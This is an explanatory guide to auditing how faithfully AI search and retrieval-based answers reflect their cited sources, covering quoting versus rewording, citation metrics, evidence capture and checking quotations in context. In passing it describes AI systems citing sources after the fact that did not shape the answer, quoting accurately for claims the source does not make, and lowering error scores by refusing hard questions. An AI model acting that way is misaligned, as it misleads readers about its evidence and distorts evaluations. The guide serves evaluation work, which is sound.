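# Auditing quoted and reworded answers from retrieval-based question answering: how faithful they are to their sources

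## What extractive and abstractive answers are, and when a source supports them

In retrieval-based question answering, a computer system searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a company's files, and builds an answer from what it finds. AI search tools such as Perplexity work this way, and so do most chatbots when they search the web. The technical literature usually calls the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The answer normally includes citations, which are numbered links to the documents, so that readers can check it.

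The system can copy passages from a document word for word, which gives an extractive answer, or restate, shorten or combine the material in new words, which gives an abstractive answer. Either kind is faithful if it contains only what its sources contain, read in context. Auditing faithfulness means comparing a sample of answers with the documents behind them. This is necessary because the language model that writes the answers can add things it picked up in training or garble what it has just retrieved, and these errors read as fluently as the rest of the answer.

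### How a system finds passages and writes a cited answer

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, built a system that shows the usual steps. For each question, it collected the text of the top 50 Google results and cut it into snippets of about 1,000 characters. A retrieval model then scored how closely each snippet matched the question and picked the top ten. The system gave the question and these snippets to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with a few worked examples and an instruction to reply in word-for-word quotations. Finally, a simple program searched the snippets for each quotation and added a citation wherever it found an exact match.

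To get reworded answers, Worledge and colleagues gave GPT-4 the quoted answer and asked for a rewrite. They then prompted the model to identify which of the original quotations supported each new sentence. The citations on reworded sentences therefore relied on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas those on quotations came from string matching.

Systems differ in when they look for sources. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing, 18% write the answer first and then look for sources, 4% retrieve while writing, and 20% use documents supplied by the user. A citation that the system finds after writing the answer is called a post-hoc citation, and its source may have played no part in the answer. According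 to Google's documentation for its Gemini chatbot, which Worledge and colleagues consulted in 2024, the pages that Gemini cited were not necessarily the ones it had used.

A language model can miscopy a quotation because it generates quotations the same way as any other text, one piece at a time. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation. After the first stage of training, the model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The researchers eliminated the remaining copying errors by restricting the model's output, so that once it had opened a quotation it could produce only strings that occur in the retrieved document.

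### Five kinds of answer

"Extractive" and "abstractive" are the ends of a scale. Worledge and colleagues mark five points on it, each defined by the logical relation between a sentence in the answer (*u*) and the set of source passages cited for it (*Q*). *Q* ⇒ *u* means that if the passages are true, the sentence must be true. *Q* ⇔ *u* means that the passages and the sentence imply each other, so they carry the same information.

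Worledge and colleagues use an example question that asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. Source 1, a NASA page, contains the words "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system", and Source 2, an astronomy site, contains "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". The entailed sentence in the table is theirs, and the other rows apply their definitions to the same two passages.

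| Kind of answer | Relation to the cited passages | The fact in this form |
|---|---|---|
| List of snippets | *u* is the source text itself | "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" [1]. "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" [2]. |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, with every passage copied inside quotation marks | "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" [1] and it "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" [2]. |
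| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u*, in new words | Ganymede, which orbits Jupiter, is the biggest moon in the solar system [1] and measures 5,268 km (3,270 miles) across [2]. |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km [1][2]. |
| Abstractive, with added claims | *Q* ⇒ only the cited part of *u* | Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km [1][2], and Galileo discovered it in 1610. |

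The entailed sentence is the best answer to the question, and it is also the first that requires some reasoning from the reader. Neither passage states that Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon. The reader has to infer this from the facts that Ganymede orbits Jupiter and is the largest moon in the solar system, and then take the diameter from the other source. The sentence also leaves out the figure in miles, which a strict paraphrase would have to keep.

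In the last row, the date of discovery is true, but neither source contains it. No citation follows the date, but a hurried reader will probably assume that the two links cover the whole sentence. An ordinary chatbot answer with no citations also belongs in this row, because every claim in it is added.

The first two kinds are extractive and the other three abstractive, although Worledge and colleagues call only the fifth "abstractive". They suspect that commercial AI search engines fall around the last two rows, but the companies do not publish enough to be sure. In their tests, as answers moved from quotation towards free rewriting, people rated them more useful but took longer to check them.

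A system designed to write only sentences that its sources imply will sometimes write one that they don't, and a system designed to quote will sometimes quote misleadingly. An audit measures how often these errors happen, so it needs a rule for deciding when a source supports a claim.

### The "according to" test

Most audits use a rule from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source supports a claim if the sentence "According to this source, [claim]" is true. Formally, a passage *P* supports a sentence *s* if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, taking *s* to mean what it meant at the time of the answer.

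The checker tests what a sentence means in its conversation, which can depend on what was said earlier. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The checker then tests the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim even if it doesn't include his age, because the checker may use short steps of arithmetic and inference.

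An answer is not supported if it adds even a small detail that the source doesn't give. Rashkin and colleagues trained their checkers with an answer stating that the New York subway opened "in late 1904", which fails because the source gives only the year. Checkers also had to reject answers that worded the source misleadingly or left out important context. The standard, borrowed from journalism, was whether the person who wrote the source would accept the answer as an accurate account of it. Checkers had to ignore whether the source itself was trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

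The test's weak point is that it assumes a generic hearer, while real checkers have different background knowledge. Suppose a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and an answer gives the length of *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the checker has to know that these three films are the trilogy. In one case from the study, an answer named an award won by Ann Veneman, but the source called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five checkers decided that the source did not support the answer. Rashkin and colleagues accept that some of this is unavoidable and let users of the test decide how strict to be.

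### Citation precision and citation coverage

The test gives a yes or no for one claim and one source. To describe a whole answer, auditors usually use two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence they are attached to. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by the attached citations. Many papers call coverage "citation recall", including *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang), which introduced this pair of measures for AI search in an audit of four commercial tools from early 2023.

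Liu and colleagues open with a three-sentence answer about recent discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, and it works well as an exercise.

1. The first sentence describes the telescope's purpose, which is to look into the dusty clouds where stars form. It has no citation.
2. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star) and with capturing the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. It cites a NASA page [1] and a CNN page [2]. The NASA page is about researchers using Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists, which is a different achievement, so [1] supports neither claim. The CNN page supports the claim about the Pillars.
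3. The third states that Webb will study the next object to arrive from interstellar space. It cites another NASA page [3], which supports it fully.

Only the third sentence is fully supported, so coverage is 1/3, or 33%. Two of the three citations, [2] and [3], support at least one claim in their sentence, so precision is 2/3, or 67%.

Liu and colleagues would give a lower precision for the same answer, because they treat partial support more strictly. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts in their scheme only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Their formula is

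precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

where *F* is the number of citations that fully support their sentence, *P* the number of partial ones that meet the condition, and *N* the total. The Ganymede sentence passes, since each of its two sources supplies a part that the other lacks. The CNN citation does not, because nothing supports the exoplanet claim beside it, and precision falls to 1/3. Given the same judgements, the stricter rule can never produce the higher figure, which matters when comparing percentages from different studies. The rule given first, the more lenient one, is that of Worledge and colleagues.

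Describing an answer takes both coverage and precision. A system could reach high coverage with very low precision by attaching a thousand links to every sentence. It could also score 100% for precision by attaching one correct link to one sentence out of ten, leaving the other nine with no links. Liu and colleagues also combine coverage and precision into a single score, F1, which is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. For the Webb answer under the lenient rule, F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 + 1/3), or 44%.

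Auditors also have to decide which sentences to count. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, however obvious (their example is "The Pope is Catholic"), because readers differ in what they find obvious. They exclude questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. Worledge and colleagues also exclude filler such as "Great question!", which was so rare that excluding it barely changed their results.

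### Faithful and false, true and unsupported

None of these measures shows whether an answer is correct, meaning true regardless of what the sources contain. An answer can be false even when its sources support it, or true without their support.

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a supposed contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An answer that attributes the ranking to his page passes the "according to" test because it is faithful to the page, even though the ranking is nonsense.

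An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, as an early test of GopherCite showed. Menick and colleagues ran the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract popular misconceptions. Human raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Part of the gap comes from lenient marking. In the passage, wings are only what the slogan promises, so a strict checker would have failed the answer for leaving out the word "slogan". The deeper problem, which Menick and colleagues also point out, is that hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has nothing true to quote.

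The opposite case, a correct answer that its source does not fully support, is probably more common. Rashkin and colleagues describe an answer correctly stating that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. Its source is a passage about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song, and the passage names the musical but gives no year. A person wrote this answer as a reference answer for a dataset, so people make this mistake as well as machines. The company Oumi found the same problem when it scored truth and support separately for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. With the Gemini 3 model, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

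Some researchers define "faithfulness" differently. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and causally influenced it. For example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take the answer from a retrieved document and cite it, or it may generate the answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The answer and citation are identical in both cases. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method of this kind and put the figure at roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also found that training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate.

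Finding this out takes experiments on the model itself. A person comparing an answer with its source can judge only whether the source supports the answer, so a manual audit measures faithfulness in that sense.

### Why a copied passage looks safe

By that measure, extractive answers have an advantage because a program can instantly confirm that a quotation matches its source, and nobody needs to judge whether a rewording has changed the meaning. Worledge and colleagues observe that a reader checking a quotation has to consider only its context, while a reworded sentence also requires checking the rewording. Menick and colleagues chose quotations over links to whole pages partly because quotations let raters judge support faster.

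But an exact match shows only that the quoted words are on the cited page, not that anyone there asserts them. One question in the tests by Worledge and colleagues was about the status of the right to property under India's constitution, and the system answered with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". Every word matches the cited page, but the page is a quiz in which the sentence is one of two statements and students must say which are correct. A passage like this, which is copied accurately but gives a false impression without its surrounding text, is an out-of-context error.

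The statement is true in Indian law, so a reader who looked it up elsewhere would find nothing wrong. But the words the system copied don't establish that it is true. If the quiz had listed a false statement in the same place, the quotation would have matched just as well.

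## Choosing the answers to audit, saving their sources and dividing them into claims

Which answers to collect depends on the purpose of the audit. A company may want to know whether one product meets a standard, such as having at least 95% of its claims supported by the cited sources. A researcher may want to know whether quoting misleads people less than rewording does.

To judge a product, auditors should ask it questions as its users would and audit whatever answers it returns. They should count errors caused by poor search results, because search is part of the product. To compare quoting with rewording, they need a quoted and a reworded answer to every question, both made from the same passages. Otherwise, a difference in error rates could come from the questions or passages rather than the wording.

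### Why both answers need the same passages

Google sometimes shows an AI Overview, which rewords its sources, alongside a Featured Snippet, which is a passage copied from a web page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined both on 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. The two appeared together for 22% of the searches, and in a third of those cases they gave inconsistent information. They draw on different pages, so each may be faithful to its own page even when they disagree. The snippets also link to commercial sites more often. The study was about the quality of health information, and its figures can't show whether copying or rewording is more faithful.

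Even with the same pages, a difference in models could explain the result. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report with citations. Two of the systems include a step that summarizes one web page at a time. In that step, 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake when the model was OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, compared with 14.9% when it was the open model gpt-oss-20b. The number of sources probably also matters. In the third system, the equivalent step summarizes all the pages found for a search, and its mistake rate was 62%. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that these were not controlled experiments, but the gaps are large enough to hide any effect of quoting.

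Systems also cite in different ways. In the 2024 tests by Worledge and colleagues, Gemini never attached more than one link to a sentence, while the entailed answers averaged 1.9 links per cited sentence. A sentence that combines facts from two pages usually needs two links, so Gemini could rarely get a full score for such a sentence. Of the Gemini sentences that failed on coverage, 84% had no link, so those failures reflect where Google chose to put links more than how well Gemini reworded its sources.

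Worledge and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same model to make all five kinds of answer from one set of quotations per question. However, only the reworded answers had citations chosen by a model, so some of their errors may come from the citing step. GPT-4 also rewrote the quoted answer without seeing the original snippets, so a quotation taken out of context could cause the same error in every reworded version. Auditors could instead give a model the same passages twice, asking once for quotations and once for a reworded answer. The reworded answer then can't inherit errors from the quoted one, but the two may rely on different passages.

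Checkers should see quoted and reworded answers in the same batch. Worledge and colleagues first collected ratings in two batches and found that the average fluency and usefulness scores of quoted answers depended on which other answers were in the batch. They repeated those ratings with answers from all seven systems together. They also prevented anyone from checking citations for the same question twice, because people work faster when they already know the source.

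### Choosing the questions

Some questions put more strain on quoting and others on rewording, so a comparison needs a mixture. Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions of four types:

- **Real searches.** These came from a public set of Google queries and represent ordinary use.
- **Requests for simpler language.** These were Google queries with "Explain to a third-grader" in front. A quoted answer on the Episcopal Church kept the words "bicameral" and "synodical", which few eight-year-olds know. The entailed version said that church leaders "work together to make sure everyone agrees", which goes further than the cited phrase, "an emphasis on shared authority".
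- **Multi-step questions.** One asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts about the films and directors and never got to "no". Rewording allows a conclusion, and with it the chance of a wrong one.
- **Medical questions.** Mistakes here can hurt people, and the answers contain many instructions, which are easy to miscount.

For the multi-step and medical questions, the datasets supplied passages chosen to contain the answer, which mostly isolates the writing step. For the other two types, the system had to find its own passages, so a bad answer could also result from a poor search.

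The source of real searches also affects which questions an audit covers. Hu and colleagues started with a public collection of 10.4 million Bing queries and kept those of at least three words that included terms such as "baby" or "pregnancy". They removed near-duplicates and used a language model to discard searches about animals and celebrities, after checking the model against 50 queries they had labelled. From the 9,516 that remained, they selected properly formed questions and balanced them by type, such as yes/no, "how to" and "why". The Bing collection leaves out very rare searches to protect privacy, so unusual medical questions are probably missing.

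For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) instead ran 55,393 of Google's trending searches over 40 days. Trending searches reflect what many people are asking that week, but 37% of the overviews they collected answered searches about sport and only 1% answered searches about health. An auditor worried about medical advice would learn little from the overall error rate. Google also shows overviews for only some searches. They appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, or 13.7% overall, so collecting 1,000 overviews takes about 7,300 searches.

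### Refusals, filler and missing citations

A refusal makes no claims, so it can't be unfaithful to a source. But it shouldn't count as a success, because a system could then improve its score by refusing difficult questions. Suppose system A answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while system B refuses 20 of them and gets 4 of the other 80 wrong. A's error rate is 10% and B's is 5%. But if six of A's errors were on the questions B refused, the two did equally well on the 80 they both answered. Auditors should compare systems on the questions that all of them answered and report refusals alongside that comparison.

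Refusal rates can differ a lot. In tests by Worledge and colleagues, their own system declined 44 of 300 questions when answers relied on retrieved pages, and Gemini declined 13. When the questions came with passages, their system declined none of 300 and Gemini declined 42. Some refusals are mistakes, as in 12 of their system's 44, where the retrieved pages did address the question.

Worledge and colleagues had good reason to leave filler out of the total, because it would lower the error rate if counted as supported and raise the rate for polite answers if counted as unsupported. *DecMetrics* (2025) also argues for excluding examples and hypotheticals, which no source could confirm.

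Automatic filters can remove too much, though. The Google tool that Worledge and colleagues used to find filler also set aside commands, including "Do not give adult cough medicine to children under age 4." Xu and colleagues instructed their claim-splitting model to leave out advice and recommendations. In a medical audit, these may be the most important sentences. A checker can turn the command into a statement, "children under 4 should not take adult cough medicine", and look for that advice in the source.

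A factual sentence with no citation, unlike filler, stays in the total and fails on coverage, even if it is faithful to something the system read. Hirsch and colleagues found a report that correctly described Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 plan to keep most of its major holdings. The agent that wrote it had received notes with a link to the shareholder letter but dropped the link. A careful audit records missing citations like this one separately from invented facts.

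### Saving the answer and its evidence

Auditors have to save an answer when they first see it, because they probably won't get it again. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text and 0.24% had identical sets of links. On average, about 16% of all the links in a pair appeared on both days.

For each answer, the auditor should:

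1. Save the question, the whole answer and every link, with the date and time, the location and the product or model version. Part of the text may be hidden behind a "Show more" button. Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for each search so that earlier searches could not influence the result.
2. Save the full text of every cited page on the same day, ideally within minutes, and note the time.
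3. Record the passage that each link points to. Some links end in a "text fragment", a piece of code that makes the browser jump to particular words and highlight them.
4. Save the system's own log of the pages it read, if there is one.
5. Match each citation to its sentence. A program can do this from the formatting of the answer, without a language model, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) do in *Cited but Not Verified*.

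Checkers need to see the text around a highlighted passage as well as the passage itself. The training material that Worledge and colleagues gave their checkers includes an answer about the origins of the video game Fortnite in which the supporting sentences come just after the highlighted words. A checker who saw only the highlight would mark a supported claim as unsupported. Checkers can also mark an unsupported claim as supported, as with the quiz sentence about property rights in India, where the problem is clear only from the rest of the page.

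The log is the best evidence of what the system retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues took the source documents from the logs instead of downloading them again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had changed. They could also spot invented links, because the log listed every address the system had retrieved. Auditors of public products rarely have this option, since the companies don't normally release their logs.

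Checking a claim against the log can also give a different result from checking it against the cited page. One report that Hirsch and colleagues examined contained a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers will pay for food safety. Two parts of the sentence were missing from the material the agent had received, so they counted as hallucinated. Yet the cited page discusses some of those points, which the model may have come across in training. An audit of support judges the claim against the page and uses the log to help explain how the claim got into the report.

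The audit file needs a row for each claim, with the supporting words beside it, because even a complete log doesn't show which passage supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents' logs record searches, retrieved papers and executed code but not the links between evidence and conclusions.

### Missing, blocked and changed pages

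A checker who can't find a claim in the saved text may conclude that the system made it up, but sometimes the problem is in the saved text.

An auditor may see only the headline and opening paragraphs of a paywalled page. Xu and colleagues found 262 such pages, under 1% of the total, and warn that their method could mark claims from the hidden part as unsupported. A bigger gap was social media, since they did not collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. They found 11.0% of claims unsupported overall. If the missing social media pages supported every claim they had marked unsupported in the answers that cited those pages, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate is probably between these two figures.

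Dead links are harder to interpret, because the page may have been removed or may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% did not work, depending on the system. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. The archive had copies for about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent and for none of GPT-4.1's.

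Their method left out pages that returned error code 403, which often means that a site is blocking automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues checked these pages with a real browser, 99.7% were live. An auditor should do the same before calling a link dead.

The archive also has gaps, and a real page that it never copied would count as invented. This pushes up Rao and colleagues' rates of invented links, although they describe those rates as lower bounds. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes a missing page with no archived copy as "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated". It also has an "unknown" category for links that fit no other category.

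Pages that change before they are saved can distort the results for a whole topic. In the climate category, Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims, against 89% overall. Most of these searches were about the weather, and the researchers had often saved the forecast pages hours or days after the answers appeared, by which time the temperatures had changed. Announcements of school closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale, and leaving out 12 answers raised the support rate for jobs and education from 77% to 88%. Saving pages sooner would only partly help, because Google takes some weather figures from a data feed and the cited page may never have contained them.

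The simplest remedy is to label claims "could not check" when their source is blocked, paywalled or gone without a copy. The auditor can then report two error rates, one assuming that the sources support all of these claims and one assuming that they support none. If the two rates are far apart, the auditor needs to get better copies of the sources before adding more answers.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

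One sentence can contain several facts, and its source may support only some of them. Checkers therefore divide it into claims that each make sense alone. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) give a sensible order for this. The splitter first picks out the part of the sentence that someone could check, then adds any context needed to understand it in isolation, and then divides it into claims. If there is nothing to check, or the missing context can't be recovered, the splitter reports this and stops.

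The context often comes from a neighbouring sentence. In one answer from the training material of Worledge and colleagues, a sentence about Wilhelm Röntgen receiving the first Nobel Prize in Physics is followed by "This recognition in 1901 highlighted the significant impact of his work". A reader needs the first sentence to know that "this recognition" means the Nobel Prize. The context can also come from the question, as it did with George Harrison's age.

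Dates and qualifiers are easier to lose, because the sentence still reads well without them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the splitter shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will seem to contradict it, even though the original sentence was right. Dropping the year would also hide an error if the system had given the wrong year.

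An example published by Xu and colleagues shows how hard it is to split an answer into claims automatically. The overview lists ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters of the 2026 NFL Draft, the event at which American football teams pick new players. The list of 13 claims has one for each channel except ESPN, so an error about ESPN would have gone uncounted. Another claim places rounds 2 to 7 "over the next two days" without giving a starting day. The list also covers the timetable twice, once in general terms and once with exact times, so a mistake in the date of the first round could count as two errors.

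Both people and programs make these mistakes. It helps if one person splits the answers into claims before anyone opens the sources, and all the checkers then work from that list. A checker who splits and judges at the same time may divide a sentence more finely after finding an error in it.

### Errors per claim, per sentence and per answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about visiting a library, and it replies in four sentences, all citing the library's website. The website supports everything except the two claims in bold.

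| Sentence in the answer | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby Library is on Bridge Street and is free to enter. | on Bridge Street; free to enter | 0 of 2 |
| It opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays and 10 a.m. on Saturdays, and closes on Sundays and public holidays. | opens at 9 on weekdays; opens at 10 on Saturdays; closed on Sundays; **closed on public holidays** | 1 of 4 |
| Members can borrow up to eight books, for three weeks at a time. | up to eight books; three weeks | 0 of 2 |
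| The building has a café and free wifi. | café; **free wifi** | 1 of 2 |

Two of the ten claims are unsupported, so the error rate is 20% of claims. These two claims are in different sentences, so two of the four sentences, or 50%, contain an error. The only answer contains an error, so the error rate is 100% of answers. If both errors had been in the same sentence, the sentence rate would have been 25% and the other two rates would have stayed the same.

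The error rate per claim also depends on how finely the splitter divides the answer. Splitting "opens at 9 on weekdays" into five claims, one for each day, would bring the total to 14 claims and lower the error rate to 14%, even though the answer is the same. The written rules for checkers have to cover such cases in advance.

Qualifiers raise the same problem. Suppose an answer states that France is in Europe and then gives the population sentence with the wrong year. If the population sentence counts as one claim, half of the answer's claims are wrong. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger count the main fact and each of its qualifiers separately, so one of four units is wrong, or 25%. Their method gives credit for the correct population figure, but it makes a misleading date look like a small mistake.

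Error rates per claim and per answer can differ just as much in real audits. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. An overview contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have no unsupported claims. The actual figure was 41.9%, partly because lengths vary and partly because errors tend to cluster. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, more than half of the claims were unsupported.

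Answer length matters especially when comparing quoting with rewording. In the tests by Worledge and colleagues, quoted answers averaged 57 words and entailed ones 33. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so an error rate per answer tends to favour entailed answers. A rate per sentence can count against them, because a sentence that contains several facts fails if any one of them does. A rate per claim is fairer in both respects, but a system can score well on it by making very few claims, so auditors should also report the number of claims per answer.

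## Checking quoted passages for lost context

When a claim on the list is a quotation, the checker has to find out whether the words are on the cited page and whether they mean the same thing there as in the answer. A program can do most of the matching, but judging the meaning takes a person with the saved page open at the quotation. The steps are:

1. Search the saved page for the exact words.
2. Read the sentences before and after the quotation, then the heading and the whole section.
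3. Work out who is speaking, and whether the author asserts the statement, denies it, reports it or merely supposes it.
4. Find out what each pronoun and linking word ("it", "that's why", "but") refers to on the page, and whether a reader of the answer would understand it the same way.
5. Look for limits of date, place or group that the quotation leaves out.
6. Search the rest of the page for anything that reverses the point.

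Every quotation leaves out some context, so missing context counts as an error only if it would mislead a reader about the source's claims.

### Matching the words

A plain text search is enough for this step if the program first makes spacing, line breaks and quotation marks uniform in both texts. Otherwise some genuine quotations will fail. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that answers by marking where a passage starts and ends in the source, so it can't invent words. About 0.6% of its passages still failed an exact match because the software had changed their spacing or punctuation. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the checker should search for each part separately and read the source text between them.

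A failed match doesn't always mean the fact is wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) searched the full text of its 17 sources, including tables, footnotes and appendices, and found that one supposed quotation in its own records was a sentence the recorder had composed from a table cell. In a case like this, the source may support the claim even though the quotation is false, so the audit file needs a separate label for altered quotations.

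Language models are a poor substitute for searching the source for a quotation, because they tend to accept quoted words that fit the topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, for the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The opinion doesn't contain that sentence, although the idea fits the principles discussed in the *Zubulake* rulings.

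Verma then tested 14 model configurations on real legal citations, some of them changed to point to the wrong page of the right case. The models were given the text of the wrong page but caught only 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They caught at least 93% of citations changed to point to an unrelated case. Judging whether a page supports a legal point is harder than finding a string of words, so these figures don't measure how well models match quotations. But a text search would have caught the *Zubulake* sentence.

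Quoted answers also contain words that are not quotations. In the system built by Worledge and colleagues, 82% of the words in quoted answers were inside quotation marks. The rest joined the quotations together, and joining words can add claims. Asked when the next *Allegiant* film was coming out, the system linked two quotations with the words "there will not be a next movie". Checkers should treat such words as a reworded claim.

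### Reading around the quotation

The quotations in those answers averaged 14.5 words, shorter than many sentences, so the checker may first have to restore the rest of the sentence. When someone asked whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients, DeepMind's GopherCite replied that "preparing food in a microwave might actually promote nutrient retention". The cited page contains those words, but the full sentence begins "And in some cases". Menick and colleagues report that raters marked the answer as supported, even though the evidence beside it included the full sentence.

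It can be harder to tell from a quotation who is speaking. GopherCite was also asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of Guy Montag, a fireman employed to burn outlawed books along with the houses they are hidden in. Montag is a character in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, but only the page title showed that this was fiction, and the raters marked the answer as supported. Court judgments cause similar trouble because a sentence may come from a dissenting judge or from a lawyer's argument that the court goes on to reject.

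A quoted pronoun loses its meaning when the name it refers to is in an earlier sentence that wasn't quoted. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*, Worledge and colleagues' system replied with a quotation beginning "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy", and never named the actress, Elaine Stritch. That answer is useless but not false. An answer that mentions another woman just before the quotation is more dangerous, because readers will assume that "she" means her.

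The date, place or group a passage applies to is often given in a heading, a table caption or an earlier paragraph. Android Authority (2026) reported in January that Google had removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests after an investigation found that they gave ranges for the results without mentioning that these depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. Those overviews were AI summaries, but a system that copied one row from a table of ranges could mislead a patient in the same way.

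The passage that reverses a quotation's point may be far from the quotation. According to Search Engine Journal, Sarah Presch, a director at the marketing software company Dragon Metrics, found that Google's Featured Snippets could take opposing statements from one article. A search for "link between coffee and hypertension" produced a passage from the Mayo Clinic about caffeine raising blood pressure. A search for "no link between coffee and hypertension" produced a passage from the same article stating that caffeine has no long-term effect. Neither snippet gives the article's full position, and a checker who read only the neighbouring sentences could easily pass both.

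Checkers can read a short web page in full. For a long report, they can read the section containing the quotation, the summary, the conclusion and any correction notice, then search the document for the quotation's main terms.

Finally, the checker should compare the quotation with the claim it is meant to support. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models can deceive, lists a form of distortion in which a model quotes a paper accurately but for a claim the paper doesn't support. GopherCite once gave "Saturday 17th March, 1977" as the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. The verse it quoted mentions the pubs running dry but contains no date, and this time the raters rejected the answer.

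### The right-to-property quotation, step by step

The quiz sentence about property rights in India, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", shows how the steps work together.

| Step | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Exact words | All 11 words are on the page. |
| Surrounding text | An instruction to "consider the following statements" comes before the quotation. After it come a second statement, about Article 300A of the constitution, and a question asking which of the statements are correct. |
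| Speaker | The speaker is whoever set the quiz. This person offers the statement for students to judge, and neither asserts nor denies it. |
| Pronouns and linking words | None causes a problem. |
| Limits | The quotation has no date, although property was a fundamental right in India until the 44th Amendment of 1978. |
| Rest of the page | The checker looks for an answer key or an explanation. |

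The quotation fails at the third step, and only the last step could change that result. If the page had an answer key marking the statement as correct, the page would support the claim, but the citation should then include the key. Without a key, the checker marks an out-of-context error, as Worledge and colleagues did. They found three faulty citations among the 1,383 in quoted answers, and all three were errors of this kind.

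### Five problems in copied summaries

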